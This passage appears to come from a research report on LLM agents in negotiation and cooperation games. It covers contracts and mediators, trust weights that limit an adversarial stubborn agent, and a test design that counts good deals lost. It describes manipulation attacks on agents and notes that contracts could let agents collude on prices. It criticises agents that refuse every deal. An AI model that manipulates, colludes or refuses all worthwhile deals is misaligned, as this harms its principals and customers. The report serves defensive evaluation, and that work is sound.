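A binding contract can remove the need to trust a promise by changing what each side gains from a move. Tewolde and colleagues tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If both sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that player 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

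| Own move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

With the contract, even a selfish agent does better by cooperating, whatever it believes about the other player.

A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than playing for oneself, and if both players delegate, each gets 2.

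In the experiments, every agent proposed a contract or a mediator, and the group voted on the proposals. Each agent then decided whether to accept the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator. Tewolde and colleagues scored the results across four games on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The average was 0.07 with no mechanism, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts. It was 0.59 when agents played repeatedly with the same partner, and 0.23 to 0.32 when they changed partners but could see each new partner's record.

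These mechanisms need someone to enforce them and agents that understand them. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the two weakest models in the test, often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. Contracts also give agents something new to bargain over. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.14, which is more than it would get from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice.

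An opponent optimised for profit might therefore learn to propose one-sided contracts and argue for them, but this test didn't include such an opponent. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that the same tools could help agents collude. Two sellers' agents could use a binding contract to keep prices high for their customers.

### Trust weights in a network

An agent that hears from several others can give less weight to the ones that have proved unreliable. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied groups of four to eight agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. They found that a formula from research on human groups described the agents' beliefs well:

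new belief = γ · original belief + (1 − γ) · [α · current belief + (1 − α) · weighted average of the neighbours' beliefs]

A high γ means an agent is strongly attached to its original belief, and a high α means it changes its current belief slowly. The weights on an agent's neighbours add up to 1. The formula explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the model and the task.

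In each group, one agent had instructions to keep defending a wrong answer. When it sat at the centre of a network in which everyone else could talk only to it, 65% of the other agents gave up a right answer, compared with 33% when everyone could talk to everyone and 24% when the attacker was at the edge. Making the agents more stubborn protects them but makes it harder for the group to agree. Abedini and colleagues therefore had the system's owner occasionally ask the agents questions with known answers and set each agent's weight by how well it did. They report that this limited the influence of attackers, including those who adapted to the method.

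The method doesn't carry over to a negotiation between two agents, because an agent with only one neighbour must give that neighbour a weight of 1, however untrustworthy the neighbour is. Only γ and α can then protect the agent. Suppose a seller's agent thinks a piano is worth 2,400 dollars, and a buyer never moves from 1,500. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the agent's estimate settles at 1,800. With γ raised to 0.5, it settles at 2,100. But the higher γ also halves how far the agent moves toward a buyer whose low figure is correct.

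A marketplace with many buyers could use trust weights if it kept a record of which buyers' claims had turned out to be true. Quiz questions would be a poor substitute, since a buyer can answer them correctly and still lie about its budget.

### A test that counts the good deals lost

An agent that never agrees to anything gets a perfect score on a test that measures only resistance. A sound test would also include counterparts who deserve a concession.

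The first-turn test from the fundraising tournament takes the least work to run, and Sadab and colleagues propose it as a standard probe for any agent in the role it will have. Even with five games per holder, its results had a correlation of −0.65 with later losses. To test a seller's agent, the counterpart could open by asking for a lower price without giving a reason. The probe is useful for comparing models or checking a model after fine-tuning, but an agent scripted to refuse the first request would pass it.

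The next part of the test needs varied opponents. In *TERMS-Bench*, each counterpart has a hidden type that the agent has to infer from the counterpart's prices and language. The tester should then search for attacks that profit from the defended agent, and repeat the search after every change to the defence. Otherwise, the test shows only that old attacks no longer work.

The honest counterparts come last. The balanced test of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues is a good model, since half of its challenges deserved acceptance. A version for the piano, with a reservation value of 1,900 dollars, could look like this:

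| Buyer | Good response | Failure to record |
|---|---|---|
| Offers compliments and no new facts | Keep the price | An unearned discount |
| Sends a genuine tuner's report of a cracked soundboard | Check the report and lower the price | A refusal to move |
| Sends a forged report | Check the report and keep the price | A discount without checking |
| Can pay no more than 1,950 and says so truthfully | Sell at 1,950 if no better buyer is likely | A lost sale |
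| Uses the tactics that a profit search found | Sell for a fair price or walk away | Any sale below the agent's limit |

The results can then be combined into one number, the principal's average surplus over a realistic mix of counterparts. The next table gives this average for the ultimatum game, using rounded results for GPT-OSS-120B and assuming that an optimised opponent takes the entire surplus from a target with a limit set in code.

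| Defence | Profit against ordinary opponents | Profit against optimised opponents | Average if 10% are optimised | Average if 50% are optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | −25 | 15.5 | −2.5 |
| Refuse every offer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject any share below 30 in code | 20 | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| Rules drawn from attacks | Unknown | 7 | Unknown | Unknown |

Refusing everything beats having no defence only if more than 44% of opponents are optimised. The limit in code does at least as well as either in every column, because it blocks no worthwhile deal. Combining the limit with the rules might win back some of the surplus that the limit leaves to the opponent, but whether that would help depends on how many ordinary deals the rules lose. Wang and colleagues could measure this by having each target with the rules play 20 games against their existing ordinary opponent.
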